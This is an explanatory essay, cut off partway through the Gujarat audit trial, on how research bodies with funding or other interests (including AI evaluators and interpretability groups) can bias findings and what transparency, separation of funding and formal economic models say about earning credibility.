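# How research bodies with funders or interests of their own earn credibility

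## Non-neutral research bodies and the ways interests reach results

A non-neutral body is a research or evaluation organisation with a known stake in its findings, through its funding, ownership, mission or views. Such bodies produce much of what the public knows about products and risks. Companies pay for most clinical trials of drugs and medical devices, charities pay for research on the diseases they exist to fight, and AI developers pay for tests of their own models. Because of this stake, an outsider who cannot repeat the work needs some reason beyond the body's word to believe a result, although the stake does not make the result wrong.

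### Kinds of interest

Medicine has a well-developed vocabulary for the problem. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a chapter of a 2009 report, defines a conflict of interest as circumstances that create a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgment about a primary one. In research, the primary interest is valid, unbiased work. The secondary interest is often money, but it may be promotion, recognition or a favour to a friend. The definition covers a researcher's situation, not her conduct, so if she owns shares in a drug company, she has a conflict even if she never thinks about them.

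A financial interest is money that a person or body stands to gain or lose depending on the result, such as a fee, a shareholding or the next grant. An institutional interest is held by the organisation as a whole. Columbia University's *Conflict of Interest* applies the term to an institution's own financial interests and those of its senior officials. The term can reasonably also cover ownership, as when a laboratory belongs to the company whose product it tests, and access dependence, where an evaluator needs a company's continued cooperation to do its work, even if no money changes hands. Commitment to a view is a belief a body holds before the study begins, for example that a class of chemicals is harmful or that people could lose control of advanced AI.

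People disagree about whether a commitment should count as a conflict of interest. In 2005 a Scottish judge, ruling against a smoker's claim against Imperial Tobacco, held that the company's well-paid experts were less biased than unpaid experts who had given their careers to the subject. Bero and Grundy (2016), in *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*, take the opposite view and offer three rules of thumb for telling conflicts from other interests. A person can in principle get rid of a conflict, for example by selling shares, but cannot get rid of her training. A conflict also pushes results in a predictable direction, whereas a desire for glory may push them either way. Finally, sponsorship can bias a whole literature, while a private conviction affects little beyond the work of the person who holds it. They also cite an analysis of expert committees at the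 US Food and Drug Administration, in which every recusal for an "intellectual" conflict led to a decision that favoured industry.

These rules fit an individual scientist better than an organisation. A body founded to warn of some danger will tend to draw both staff and donors who fear it, so its errors, if it makes them, will probably lean one way and spread well beyond one person. Sheldon (2005), in *Focus on the Funding and Production of Evidence Rather Than Its Publication*, made the related point that governments and disease charities can also bias the research they sponsor. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), a paper on outside checks of AI, disclosure and recusal can manage financial conflicts, but political and ideological ones are harder to identify and contain.

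### Being credible and being trusted

A research body is credible if it gives outsiders good reason to believe it, whether or not they trust it. The philosopher Onora O'Neill drew a similar distinction between trustworthiness and trust in *What makes a Good Auditor?* She cited a 2007 British poll in which 90% of respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18% said the same of journalists. Such polls measure attitudes, which are poor evidence of who deserves trust. Professional investors trusted Bernard Madoff with billions, and some parents who distrusted the MMR vaccine exposed their children to measles.

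Credibility in this sense is also different from honesty. A laboratory may do scrupulous work behind closed doors and still give outsiders nothing to go on. (Usage varies. Metzen, in *Trust in Scientific Expertise and the Varying Demands of Value Transparency*, keeps "credibility" for how others perceive an expert, which is closer to "trusted" here.)

The National Academies chapter argues that most people affected by a finding cannot judge the research themselves, and that those who can may do so only after the damage is done. This is its response to researchers who resent questions about their funding and often reply that readers should judge the work itself. The chapter adds that many research decisions are close calls, with plausible reasons on several sides. Interests can influence these decisions most easily, and a series of defensible choices that all favor the same conclusion can produce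 a misleading result without a single false statement.

### Where an interest can enter

The National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023), a workshop record, describes what Lisa Bero and her colleagues call the cycle of bias. Interests can influence a study's question, method, conduct and publication, and what is published then shapes the next question. The National Academies' summary of the workshop also lists the choice of principal investigator and the availability of data. Dividing the process into seven points makes it easier to check one point at a time, and an invented study can illustrate all seven.

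Suppose a company makes a spray-on sealant for kitchen worktops. Some fitters who apply it have developed coughs, and the company pays an institute to find out whether the product is safe.

A company's interests can first affect research through the choice of question. A company that makes worktop sealant, for example, would rather study whether a sealed worktop gives off fumes in a customer's kitchen a week later than what daily spraying does to a fitter's lungs. The answer to its preferred question will probably be reassuring and true. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* reports a similar pattern in food research, where 40% of the projects that the food industry sponsored concerned lack of physical activity and 10% concerned the consumption of highly processed food.

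Even if the institute insists on studying the fitters, the company's interests can still affect the result through the choice of researchers. Of the qualified lung specialists, the company favours one who has argued in print for years that complaints like these mostly come from smoking. She sincerely believes this, so nobody has to pressure her.

She designs the study to compare sixty fitters who use the sealant with sixty who use a rival product, over six months. If the rival also irritates the lungs, the comparison will hide the harm the two products share. Six months may also be too short for asthma to appear, and the groups are small. Even if the sealant doubled the rate of new asthma from 5% to 10%, she could expect only about six cases against three, a difference that could easily arise by chance. Drug companies have made similar choices of comparator. A 2006 overview cited in *The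 intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* found that most industry-funded trials tested a drug against a placebo, another of the company's own drugs or a different dose of the same drug.

Limits on access to data are harder to see. The company holds its fitters' health records and passes on only those of people still on the payroll, leaving out anyone who fell ill and quit. The paper can still truthfully state that all its authors had access to the data. *Collaboration between academics and industry in clinical trials* (Rasmussen, Bero and colleagues, 2018) examined 200 fully industry-funded trials in leading medical journals. In 144 of them, some or all authors declared access to data, but only nine papers specified what sort of data, and only two of those reported access to the raw data.

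Whoever analyses the data has to decide what counts as a case. Counting any new wheeze gives fifteen cases against five, which would pass the usual statistical test, but counting only asthma diagnosed by a specialist gives six against three, which would not. A statistician on the company's staff can try both definitions, with and without the smokers, and report only one combination. Funders took part in the data analysis in 73% of the trials that Rasmussen and colleagues studied, and academic authors did in 40%.

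If the result still looks bad, the company may be able to influence whether it is published. Its contract may give it ninety days to review the manuscript and a right to ask for changes. Or it may have commissioned three studies and let only the two reassuring ones appear, which is selective reporting. Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues (2016), in *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights*, examined archived plans of clinical trials approved between 2000 and 2003. Of the 456 plans that mentioned a publication agreement, 393 gave the industry partner a right to disapprove or at least review manuscripts. A right to review is much weaker than a veto, but the researchers counted the two together because the wording was often ambiguous, so the figure does not show how many sponsors could have blocked a paper.

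Interests can last affect how conclusions are worded. A research body could accurately describe the same result as "users of the sealant developed asthma twice as often, in a study too small to exclude chance" or as "the study found no significant difference in asthma". Journalists and hurried readers often read only the conclusion.

The sealant company's moves are realistic. Legg, Hatchard and Gilmore (2021), in *The Science for Profit Model*, drew on 68 publications about eight industries and found companies funding "safe" research, controlling design and analysis, and suppressing unfavourable results. They looked for publications about corporate influence, so their work describes the methods but does not measure how common they are.

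### What each kind of transparency exposes

Elliott (2020) points out in *A Taxonomy of Transparency in Science* that scientists can be transparent about many things, for many reasons and on behalf of many people. Five kinds of disclosure matter most for a non-neutral body, and each would reveal something different about the sealant study.

| Transparency about | What the body discloses | Entry points it exposes |
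|---|---|---|
| Funding | Who paid, how much and for what | Choice of question, if readers can see everything the funder paid for; otherwise only a general warning |
| Interests | Shares, fees, ownership and public positions of the researchers and the institute | Choice of researchers |
| Methods | The study plan, with the comparison group, duration and definition of a case | Study design; changes to the analysis and unpublished studies, if the plan was public in advance |
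| Data and code | The records used and the calculations run on them | Analysis; wording of conclusions |
| Contract terms | Who holds the data, who may review or block a paper | Access to data; decision to publish; wording, if the funder may edit |

The methods row depends heavily on timing. Preregistration means publicly recording the hypotheses and the analysis before anyone knows the results. If the researcher had registered "any new wheeze" as her measure, a reader could see that she later switched to specialist diagnosis. Readers can't detect such a switch from a plan that she first publishes along with the results.

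Funding disclosures are familiar but reveal little by themselves. Readers who see the sealant maker named know that something may have gone wrong at any of seven points, but not which. Metzen notes that a bare disclosure can lower trust in sound work, and that advisers who have disclosed an interest may feel freer to give slanted advice. She distinguishes transparency, where the information is available somewhere, from publicity, where the intended audience can understand it, and from accountability, where that audience can object and the expert has to respond. A file of code, for example, can be available to everyone even though only specialists can understand it.

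Contract terms are in some ways the most revealing item in the table, but authors' summaries of them are unreliable. Kasenda and colleagues compared 25 papers whose authors suggested that they had been free to publish with the original trial plans, and found restrictions in 18 of the plans.

Open data and code permit a test of reproducibility, which the National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines as getting consistent results from the same data, code and conditions of analysis. Replication means asking the same question with new data. An outsider who reran the sealant analysis on the payroll records would get six cases against three every time, but the analysis would still leave out the fitters who quit. A team that replicated the study with new fitters might catch the omission if it included former ones, but would repeat it if it copied the original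 recruitment. A failed replication would not by itself show that the original result was wrong, since the new fitters may differ from the old ones in some unnoticed way.

### Separating funding from direction

Disclosure does not reduce the funder's power. Separating funding from research direction means that those who pay do not choose the questions, methods and staff, or decide what the body publishes and when. At the same National Academies workshop, David Michaels, a public health researcher, said that polluters and makers of hazardous chemicals should pay for the research and have no control over it.

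Under full separation, the sealant company might pay into a fund. A panel with no ties to the company would choose to study the fitters' lungs and pick a team by open competition, which deals with the first two entry points. The team would design the study and do its own analysis. The contract would deny the company editorial control, meaning any right to approve, change, delay or block a publication, and so protect the decision to publish and the wording. Access to data is harder to secure because the company still holds the records. It would have to commit in advance to handing over all of them, or a regulator would have to compel it to.

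Partial separation is easier to agree on but protects less. A promise of editorial independence covers only the last two points, and a company that has already picked the question and the researcher gives up little by making it. Full separation is rare in medicine. Rasmussen and colleagues classed eight of their 200 trials as independent of the funder, and in four of those eight the lead academic author had other conflicts of interest with the same company. Even full separation leaves the funder free to stop paying next year, and researchers know it. It also doesn't address the body's own commitments, since a panel already sure that the sealant is dangerous can bias a study without any influence from a funder.

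### AI evaluators and interpretability groups

AI evaluation organisations measure what AI models can do and how they behave. They write benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a method of scoring. They also give models long tasks to carry out as agents, try to provoke dangerous or deceptive behaviour, and sometimes review a developer's safety practices. Interpretability organisations study the inside of a model, which is an enormous collection of numbers. They try to work out which internal patterns correspond to which concepts or steps of reasoning, and whether altering a pattern changes the model's behaviour. Evaluators can do much of their work through the interface that customers use, but interpretability researchers generally need the model's internals, which only the developer has unless it has released them.

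The organisations have different sources of funding. METR, a non-profit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of advanced AI agents, runs mainly on donations. It takes no money from AI companies, though they give it a significant amount of free access to their models. Such donors usually have no product to protect, but they may have firm views about AI. Governments fund bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute, and they have their own interests, such as growing their domestic industry.

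Other evaluators take fees from developers. If the developer also chooses the evaluator, the arrangement is called "auditee pays". Many bodies have more than one source of funding. According to its *Funders* page, Epoch AI is a non-profit funded mostly by grants and donations, including $22.7 million from the foundation Coefficient Giving in October 2026, and it has also worked for OpenAI (on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, among other things), Google DeepMind and xAI. When it chooses partners, Epoch AI asks whether it will have full editorial independence over what it can publish, and it promises to disclose industry sponsorship. It also keeps part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, an interest that a list of donors or clients would not reveal.

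Investors fund another group, including the interpretability start-up Goodfire. Such a company has to persuade customers and shareholders that its methods work, so it has a stake in its own technique as well as in any particular model. Finally, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind fund their own evaluation and interpretability teams. These teams have the best access to the models, but they are also the least separate from the people who sell them.

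Most of these groups also depend on developers for access, which sorting them by funding does not show. Developers decide who may examine their models and in what form, and researchers who probe them risk losing access or facing legal threats, as *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes in its survey of earlier work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading companies, accepts both non-profit and for-profit auditors, but warns that either kind might come to believe that future work or continued access depends on favourable findings.

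## What formal models predict about interested sources

Since the early 1980s, economists have studied how much a reader can learn from a source that has a stake in her decision. Their main tool is the formal model, a small mathematical description of what each party knows, wants and can do. From it they derive an equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour in which nobody could do better by changing only their own behaviour. Economists can use such a model to prove that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, and can show that a safeguard would fail even if everybody observed it. The model does not measure how often those assumptions hold.

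*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most theoretical studies of direct communication into two families. In one, a sender can say anything without penalty and nobody can check it. In the other, the sender can withhold evidence but cannot falsify it. A research body that publishes only its conclusions resembles the first kind of sender. A body that also publishes its data can still omit evidence, but will find it harder to fabricate.

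### Claims that nobody can check

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows a number and a reader who has to act on it. Suppose the sender is the institute that tests the worktop sealant. It knows how much sealant a fitter can safely spray in a day, on a scale from 0 to 1, while the regulator who has to set the legal limit considers every value equally likely. The regulator wants the limit to equal the safe amount, and her loss is the square of her error. The institute wants to please its funder a little, so its target is 0.05 above the safe amount, and its loss is the square of the limit's distance from that target.

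If the regulator took the institute's figure at face value, the institute would add 0.05 to it. She would expect this and subtract 0.05, so the institute would add 0.10, and so on without end. No exact figure can therefore be credible, but a vaguer message such as "low", "medium" or "high" can be. She responds to it by setting the limit in the middle of the range it covers.

The institute will use these words truthfully only if it is indifferent between two neighbouring words when the safe amount is on the boundary between them. Its target is then 0.05 above the boundary, which must be halfway between the two limits the regulator would set. If the lower range has length *l* and the upper range has length *u*, the halfway point is (*u* − *l*)/4 above the boundary. So *u* − *l* must be 0.2, four times the bias, and each range is 0.2 longer than the one below it.

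Three ranges of length *L*, *L* + 0.2 and *L* + 0.4 fill the scale if *L* is about 0.13, which puts the cut points near 0.13 and 0.47. Four ranges would need a total length of at least 1.2, so the institute can send at most three distinct messages. The regulator responds with limits of about 0.07, 0.30 and 0.73. Her average squared error falls from 0.083 with no message to 0.016, so a slightly biased source that nobody can check still removes about four fifths of her uncertainty. The "high" message is the least informative, covering more than half the scale, because the institute would like to exaggerate upward.

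The result depends heavily on the size of the bias. A bias of 0.01 would allow seven messages, while with a bias of 0.25 or more the institute could not tell the regulator anything informative. Crawford and Sobel proved that, under fairly general conditions, equilibrium messages convey ranges in this way, and that communication can be more informative when the two parties' aims are closer. Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected errors in the proof in a corrigendum, and the theorem still holds. There is always also an equilibrium in which the regulator ignores the institute and the institute, knowing this, says nothing useful.

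### Evidence that a reader can check

Now suppose that the institute can withhold its study but cannot lie about the result, because anyone may inspect any study it publishes. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, analysed this situation as a sale. A salesman may report or conceal any of his data about a product but may not misreport it, and the buyer purchases more the better she believes the product to be. Sanford Grossman had already made essentially the same argument, as Milgrom acknowledged.

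Suppose the study grades the sealant's safety from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), every grade is equally likely beforehand, and everyone knows the study is finished. If the institute never published, readers would guess the average grade, 3, so an institute with a 4 or 5 would do better to publish. Once readers expect that, they take silence to mean a 1, 2 or 3 and guess 2, so an institute with a 3 also gains by publishing. Readers then take silence to mean a 1 or 2, for an average of 1.5, so an institute with a 2 publishes too. After that, readers take silence to mean a 1, and an institute with a 1 gains nothing by hiding it.

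Economists call this unravelling. The institute reveals all its information, although it has no wish to be candid and no law compels it to. But Milgrom also assumed that the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", and he called this assumption extreme.

The process stops early if readers cannot tell whether a study exists. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, build on a model that Ronald Dye published in 1985, in which a sender may have no evidence and cannot prove that he has none. Silence then has an innocent explanation. To see how much this matters, let the safety score run evenly from 0 to 100 and let *p* be the chance that the institute has a study at all. If it hides every score below some cut-off *t*, a reader who hears nothing averages two possibilities, that no study exists (in which case her best guess remains 50) and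 that a study exists with a score somewhere below *t* (average *t*/2). In equilibrium her guess equals the cut-off:

*t* = [(1 − *p*) × 50 + *p* × (*t*/100) × (*t*/2)] / [(1 − *p*) + *p* × (*t*/100)]

If there is an even chance that a study exists (*p* = 0.5), the cut-off *t* is about 41. The institute can then hide two fifths of all possible results, and readers who hear nothing still think the sealant is only somewhat worse than average. The cut-off drops to 24 if *p* is 0.9, and to 9 if *p* is 0.99. An institute that never ran a study also suffers, because readers cannot distinguish it from one that is hiding a bad result.

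Publishing evidence can harm the source, for instance by revealing a recipe to competitors. Kartik and colleagues note that such harm prevents full disclosure even when readers know that the evidence exists, since the benefit of publishing a middling result may not outweigh the harm.

### Reporting the best of many tests

Milgrom also considered a buyer who has time for only a few of the salesman's many observations. The salesman shows her the most favourable ones, and she assumes the rest are no better than the worst of these. She can protect herself this way because she knows how many observations there are, which readers of published research often don't know.

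When no effect exists, a statistical test at the 5% level still gives a false positive one time in twenty. If a company runs ten independent tests of a worthless product, the chance of no false positives is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%, so the chance of at least one is about 40%. With twenty tests it is 64%. In a two-sided test, half of the false positives count against the product, so the chance of at least one that favours the company in ten tests is about 22%. These chances are usually lower when the tests reuse the same data, because the tests are then not independent. A reader who knew about all ten tests could demand that each one pass at the 0.5% level, which would bring the overall risk of a false positive back to roughly 5%.

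*How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) adds selective reporting to a computer simulation of a scientific community. The simulated scientists choose between treatment A, which everyone knows works half the time, and treatment B, which in fact works slightly more often, say 55% of the time. Each round, those who favour B try it on a number of patients and share the results with their neighbours in a network. Everyone then revises their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for adjusting a probability to new evidence. A group of policy makers, initially sceptical of B, runs no trials and learns from some of the scientists. A propagandist who wants the policy makers to prefer A also sends them results.

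In one version, the propagandist runs trials of B as an honest scientist would, but reports only those in which B did badly. The best strategy is to make the trials as small as possible. If B works 55% of the time, a trial of ten patients has about a 26% chance of producing fewer than five successes, while a trial of a thousand patients has less than a 0.1% chance of producing fewer than 500. A propagandist with a thousand patients should therefore run a hundred trials of ten and publish the 26 or so in which B did badly. In the simulations, propagandists who ran a few large trials did not mislead anyone.

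These policy makers are much easier to fool than Milgrom's buyer because they apply Bayes' rule correctly to each result they receive but never ask why someone sent it. Weatherall and colleagues suggest that readers might adjust for this, but add that some reasonable-looking ways of discounting unreliable sources can leave a community permanently divided.

### Choosing the experiment

Even if a funder must publish every result in full, and everyone knows it, the funder can still gain by choosing which experiment to run. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, showed this with a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, and a judge who wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. Both initially believe the probability of guilt is 0.3. The prosecutor chooses what to investigate (whom to call, which forensic tests to order), the judge sees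 exactly what the prosecutor chose, and the law requires the prosecutor to report the outcome truthfully.

With no investigation, the judge always acquits, because innocence is more likely. With a perfect one, she convicts the 30% of defendants who are guilty. The prosecutor's best choice is an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three sevenths of the innocent ones. It then points to guilt in 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 60% of cases. Half of those defendants are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict, because the model assumes that she convicts when the odds are even. She therefore convicts 60% of defendants, even though she knows that 70% are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to produce convictions.

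She makes no mistake in doing so. When the investigation points to innocence, the defendant is certainly innocent, and when it points to guilt, the defendant is as likely to be guilty as innocent, so she would do no better by acquitting. But the investigation doesn't make her verdicts more accurate overall. Without it, she would acquit everyone and be right 70% of the time. With it, she is still right 70% of the time, because she correctly convicts in 30% of cases and correctly acquits in 40%.

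The sealant company can do the same. Suppose the regulator thinks there is a 30% chance that the sealant is safe and will approve it if a trial raises that chance to at least 50%. The company would like a trial that every safe product passes and that three sevenths of unsafe ones pass too, perhaps because it is short and uses small groups. Even if the company publishes the protocol, the data and the code, the regulator will approve 60% of such products. Kamenica and Gentzkow give the compulsory registration of clinical trials as an example that fits their assumptions, because it binds the sponsor to a design in advance. Registration is a good defence against hidden studies, but it doesn't stop a sponsor from choosing a design that favours its product.

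A sponsor can even benefit from being easy to check. In *Covert Learning and Disclosure*, Escudé (2026) studied a sender who gathers information unobserved and can misreport it only within limits. The reader is as sceptical as possible and ends up learning everything the sender found. The sender still gains when her claims are easier to verify, much as she would if she could commit herself in advance.

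The regulator could protect herself if she could commit to approving only products that are at least 90% likely to be safe. The company's best trial would then pass only about one unsafe product in 21, and she would approve a third of products instead of 60%. But the rule is hard to keep, because a regulator who thinks approving an unsafe product is as bad as rejecting a safe one will want to approve a product that turns out to be 70% likely to be safe. An easier defence is to obtain more evidence. Without the rule, a favourable result leaves her at exactly even odds that the product is safe, so even a small independent test would improve her decisions.

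The prosecutor also succeeds in large part because the judge has only two options. Kamenica and Gentzkow also analysed a case in which a politician can set a policy anywhere on a scale and a lobbyist wants some mixture of the best policy and a fixed extreme. The lobbyist does best to pay for a completely revealing study if the best policy counts for more than half of the mixture, and for no study if it counts for less. He never wants a slanted study, and Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that this fits poorly with the observation that industry-funded studies often favour the industry. They suggest that the audience may not be fully rational, that sponsors may be unable to commit to honest reporting, or that real payoffs differ from those in the example.

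### Bias without dishonest researchers

The funder in these models chooses what to publish or what to test. A funder can also influence research without interfering in it, by choosing whom to pay. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) starts from a medical disaster. Irregular heartbeats set off most heart attacks, so some cardiologists reasoned that drugs to suppress them would save lives. Bernard Lown, at Harvard, was wary of the drugs, and his group judged them by whether patients died, which took years to find out. Drug companies funded Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle, who measured the heartbeat itself, which took days or weeks. When Winkle found signs of deadly side effects and began more rigorous tests, the companies cancelled his contracts. Morganroth went on to chair a conference on how to evaluate the drugs, and the heartbeat measure gradually became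 standard.

In 1989, a large trial showed that the drugs increased deaths. Holman and Bruner cite an estimate that the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, or possibly hundreds of thousands. Yet Morganroth advocated the same methods before and after he took industry money, and several industry-funded researchers helped lead the trial that exposed the danger. The companies didn't need to corrupt anyone, because they could find researchers who already held convenient views and help them do more work.

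In Holman and Bruner's simulation, no researcher changes her method or her beliefs because of the company's money, so the money cannot influence researchers without their noticing. Twenty researchers compare a drug, which works 45% of the time, with no treatment, which works 50% of the time. Each researcher's method has its own bias, which makes the drug look better or worse than it is. Researchers differ in how many trials they run per round, and occasionally one leaves. Her replacement copies the method of an existing researcher, chosen with a probability proportional to that researcher's output. The company pays for extra trials by anyone whose method is biased toward the drug by more than a set amount.

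Even modest funding of this kind makes the group noticeably less likely to settle on the better option, and more funding lowers the chance further. The funded researchers produce more of the evidence their colleagues see and train more of the next generation. A researcher who runs 75 trials a round and receives money for another 100 is more than twice as likely to train a given newcomer as an unfunded colleague who also runs 75. If everyone uses the same method, however, the company cannot select researchers by method, and its money does not have this effect.

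Public money can make the problem worse. When Holman and Bruner added a public agency that funds the most productive researchers, it mostly funded those whose output the company had already raised. The group did significantly better when the agency ignored industry-funded trials in judging productivity. The company in the simulation knows each researcher's bias in advance, which no real company does, but the makers of heart drugs only had to look at who was measuring heartbeats. Perhaps more seriously, the model leaves out anything like the 1989 trial, which was good enough to make people abandon a method that many of them had learned from their teachers.

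A company can also mislead policy makers without giving any grants. In the other version of their simulation, Weatherall and colleagues had the propagandist produce no research and forward to policy makers only the scientists' results that favoured A. Every result was genuine and came from a scientist who wanted the truth. In many of the simulations, the scientists became more than 99% confident of the right answer while the policy makers became nearly certain of the wrong one.

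On average, each round multiplies a policy maker's confidence in B by two factors, one above 1 for the evidence she gets directly from scientists and one below 1 for what the propagandist sends. If the product of the two is below 1, her confidence tends to fall, and a longer scientific debate gives the propagandist more time to lower it. Larger studies help the policy makers because fewer of them point against B by chance. Listening to more scientists also helps. Adding scientists whom the policy makers do not listen to often hurts, since it gives the propagandist more results against B to choose from. Even a journalist with no agenda, who passes on one result for each side every round, slowed the policy makers down and never helped them.

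Any interested body can share results selectively, including a charity or a campaign that sincerely believes what it circulates. Most conflict-of-interest rules do not cover this, because the scientists whose results are shared have no financial ties to disclose. Schöppl (2025), in *Industry influencing collective scientific reasoning*, simulated a less simplified form of inquiry and concluded that industry could plausibly mislead a community either by filtering its own results or by steering scientists towards uninformative experiments. All such simulations are highly idealised, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science* cautions. They show that honest work can add up to a biased picture, but not how much of the bias in any real literature arose this way.

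### Opposed advocates

Adding a second source with the opposite interest may partly solve the problem of relying on one interested source, as in a courtroom. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined the common belief that such competition brings out all the relevant facts. Competition may be unnecessary for a sophisticated and well-informed reader, who can rely on unravelling. It is generally not enough for a less sophisticated reader, but it can help if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. In a later paper on competition between persuaders, Gentzkow and Kamenica describe the condition for full revelation, which is that somebody must want the truth known, whatever it is. If the sealant is safe, the company will prove it, and if it is dangerous, the fitters' union will.

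This works only if each side has the evidence and cannot fake it. Vaccari (2023) notes that in many situations misreporting is possible at a reasonable cost. The evidence can also be missing without anyone noticing. If the coughs came from a cleaning fluid that both the company and the union wanted to keep using, neither would pay for a study that showed it.

Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, argued that two partisans may gather evidence better than one neutral investigator. In their model, the investigators' employer can tie pay only to the final decision. Suppose a ministry may tighten the rules on sealants, relax them or leave them alone. Searching for evidence of harm and searching for evidence that the rules are too strict each cost 1 unit and succeed with probability 0.4. If both searches succeed or both fail, the ministry leaves the rules alone.

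Paying a lone investigator when the rules stay the same would reward idleness, so the ministry pays her a bonus only when they change. The rules change 40% of the time if she searches on one side and 48% of the time if she searches on both, because findings on opposite sides cancel out. The bonus must be 12.5 units to make the extra eight percentage points worth the cost of the second search, so the ministry pays 6 units on average for work that costs 2. If the ministry instead hires an advocate for each side, who earns a bonus only if that side wins, searching raises each advocate's chance of winning from zero to 24%. A bonus of about 4.2 units is then enough, and the ministry pays 2 units on average in total. If each search succeeded half the time, a second search would not make a change any more likely, and no bonus would induce a lone investigator to do both searches.

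If the lone investigator found strong evidence on both sides, she would also have an incentive to hide the evidence for one side, because doing so would earn her the bonus. *Partisan Advocates* extends the analysis to contracts that can reward the information itself, and again finds that partisans are cheaper to hire than impartial agents.

This is the best theoretical case for having competing interested bodies, each of which says openly which side it is on. The main doubt is that real opponents are rarely evenly matched. The sealant company can afford a hundred studies, while the fitters are scattered and may not know that their coughs have a common cause.

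An additional advocate does not always help, either. Kartik and colleagues found that the effect depends on whether publishing or concealing is costly. Suppose publishing is costly, and the company has a result just good enough to justify the cost. It publishes because silence would leave readers with a lower opinion of the sealant than its own. If the union also reports, the company expects the union's evidence to move readers closer to the company's own view, so silence will do it less harm and it publishes less. Readers can end up worse off with two opposed sources than with one. If concealment is costly instead, perhaps because a regulator fines companies caught hiding evidence, each source publishes more when the other does.

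### Shopping for a certifier

Evaluators who compete to be hired by the same company differ from advocates on opposite sides. Suppose each evaluator is honest but passes an unsafe product 20% of the time. A company that can try four of them independently, and show customers only a pass, will get at least one pass for an unsafe product 59% of the time.

Lerner and Tirole (2006), in *A Model of Forum Shopping*, studied a product's owner who can choose among certifiers, some closer to the owner's interests and others closer to users'. The owner picks the most lenient certifier whose approval will persuade users. Suppose users accept a product if they think it at least 50% likely to be safe, and certifiers pass every safe product. If users initially think the product 30% likely to be safe, approval will persuade them as long as the certifier passes no more than 43% of unsafe products. If they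 initially think it 45% likely to be safe, the limit rises to 82%. Owners with a good reputation can therefore use lenient certifiers, while weaker ones have to accept a strict certifier or offer users concessions, such as better terms.

Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2012), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, applied similar reasoning to the agencies that grade bonds. The issuer of a bond pays for a rating only if it decides to use it, and some investors take ratings at face value. An agency that inflates a rating wins business now but risks its reputation if the bond fails. In this model, competition between agencies can make the problem worse, because issuers have more ratings to choose from. Inflated ratings are also more likely in booms and when more investors are trusting. But even a monopoly provider may sell imprecise information when greater precision would cost it nothing, as Kastl, Pagnozzi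 and Piccolo (2018) found in *Selling information to competitive firms*.

### Remedies and their assumptions

Each model supports a different remedy, and each depends on at least one assumption that may well be false in practice.

| Model | Remedy it supports | Doubtful assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Unverifiable claims (Crawford and Sobel) | Consult sources whose aims are close to the reader's, and read their figures as rough ranges | The reader knows the size and direction of the bias |
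| Verifiable evidence (Milgrom; Dye) | Register every study when it starts, and treat a missing result as a bad one | Readers notice silence and draw the sceptical conclusion |
| Selective reporting and sharing (Weatherall and colleagues) | Run fewer, larger studies, and consult many scientists directly | Readers never allow for selection |
| Choice of experiment (Kamenica and Gentzkow) | Let someone other than the funder design the study, or add an independent test | The funder can choose any design and always reports the result |
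| Selection of researchers (Holman and Bruner) | Ignore industry-funded output when awarding public grants | The company knows in advance whose methods favour it |
| Opposed advocates (Dewatripont and Tirole) | Fund a body on each side | The two sides are equally able to find evidence |
| Shopping for ratings (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro) | Charge fees in advance and publish every rating | Exposure of an inflated rating costs the agency future business |

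The models differ most in how suspicious they assume the reader is, from Milgrom's buyer, who suspects everything she has not seen, to Weatherall and colleagues' policy makers, who suspect nothing. A drug regulator with its own statisticians is probably closer to the buyer, and most newspaper readers are closer to the policy makers. A register of studies will therefore do little for the public unless somebody acts on the gaps, for example a regulator that refuses approval when a registered study has no published result.

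A promise of editorial independence would change nothing in two of these models. Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor already has to report whatever he finds, and Holman and Bruner's researchers already share all their results, yet the interested party still gets the conclusion it wants more often than the facts warrant. To prevent that, someone else has to choose the design and the researchers. A trial in the Indian state of Gujarat did something similar by assigning environmental auditors to factories at random and paying them from a common fund.

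## Experiments on who pays the evaluator and on disclosing funding

Unlike formal models, experiments can show how far real evaluators favour whoever pays them and how well real readers correct for it, at least among the people who take part. Experimenters randomly assign people or firms to different arrangements, so the groups start out alike and any later difference between them probably comes from the arrangement. The most informative experiment on payment is the Gujarat trial. The experiments on disclosure are smaller, and most were done in laboratories or by questionnaire.

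### The Gujarat audit trial

Since 1996, the Gujarat High Court has required factories with a high potential to pollute to undergo an environmental audit every year. Under the original rules, each factory hired and paid its own auditor. Auditors visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and sent a report to the factory and to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. As safeguards, a team could audit at most 15 factories a year, a firm could audit the same factory for no more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certificate.

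The safeguards did not work. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that the regulator, the auditors and the factories all considered the audits unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (some $480) on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, by far the most common kind, cost around 40,000. At that price, many auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements they reported.

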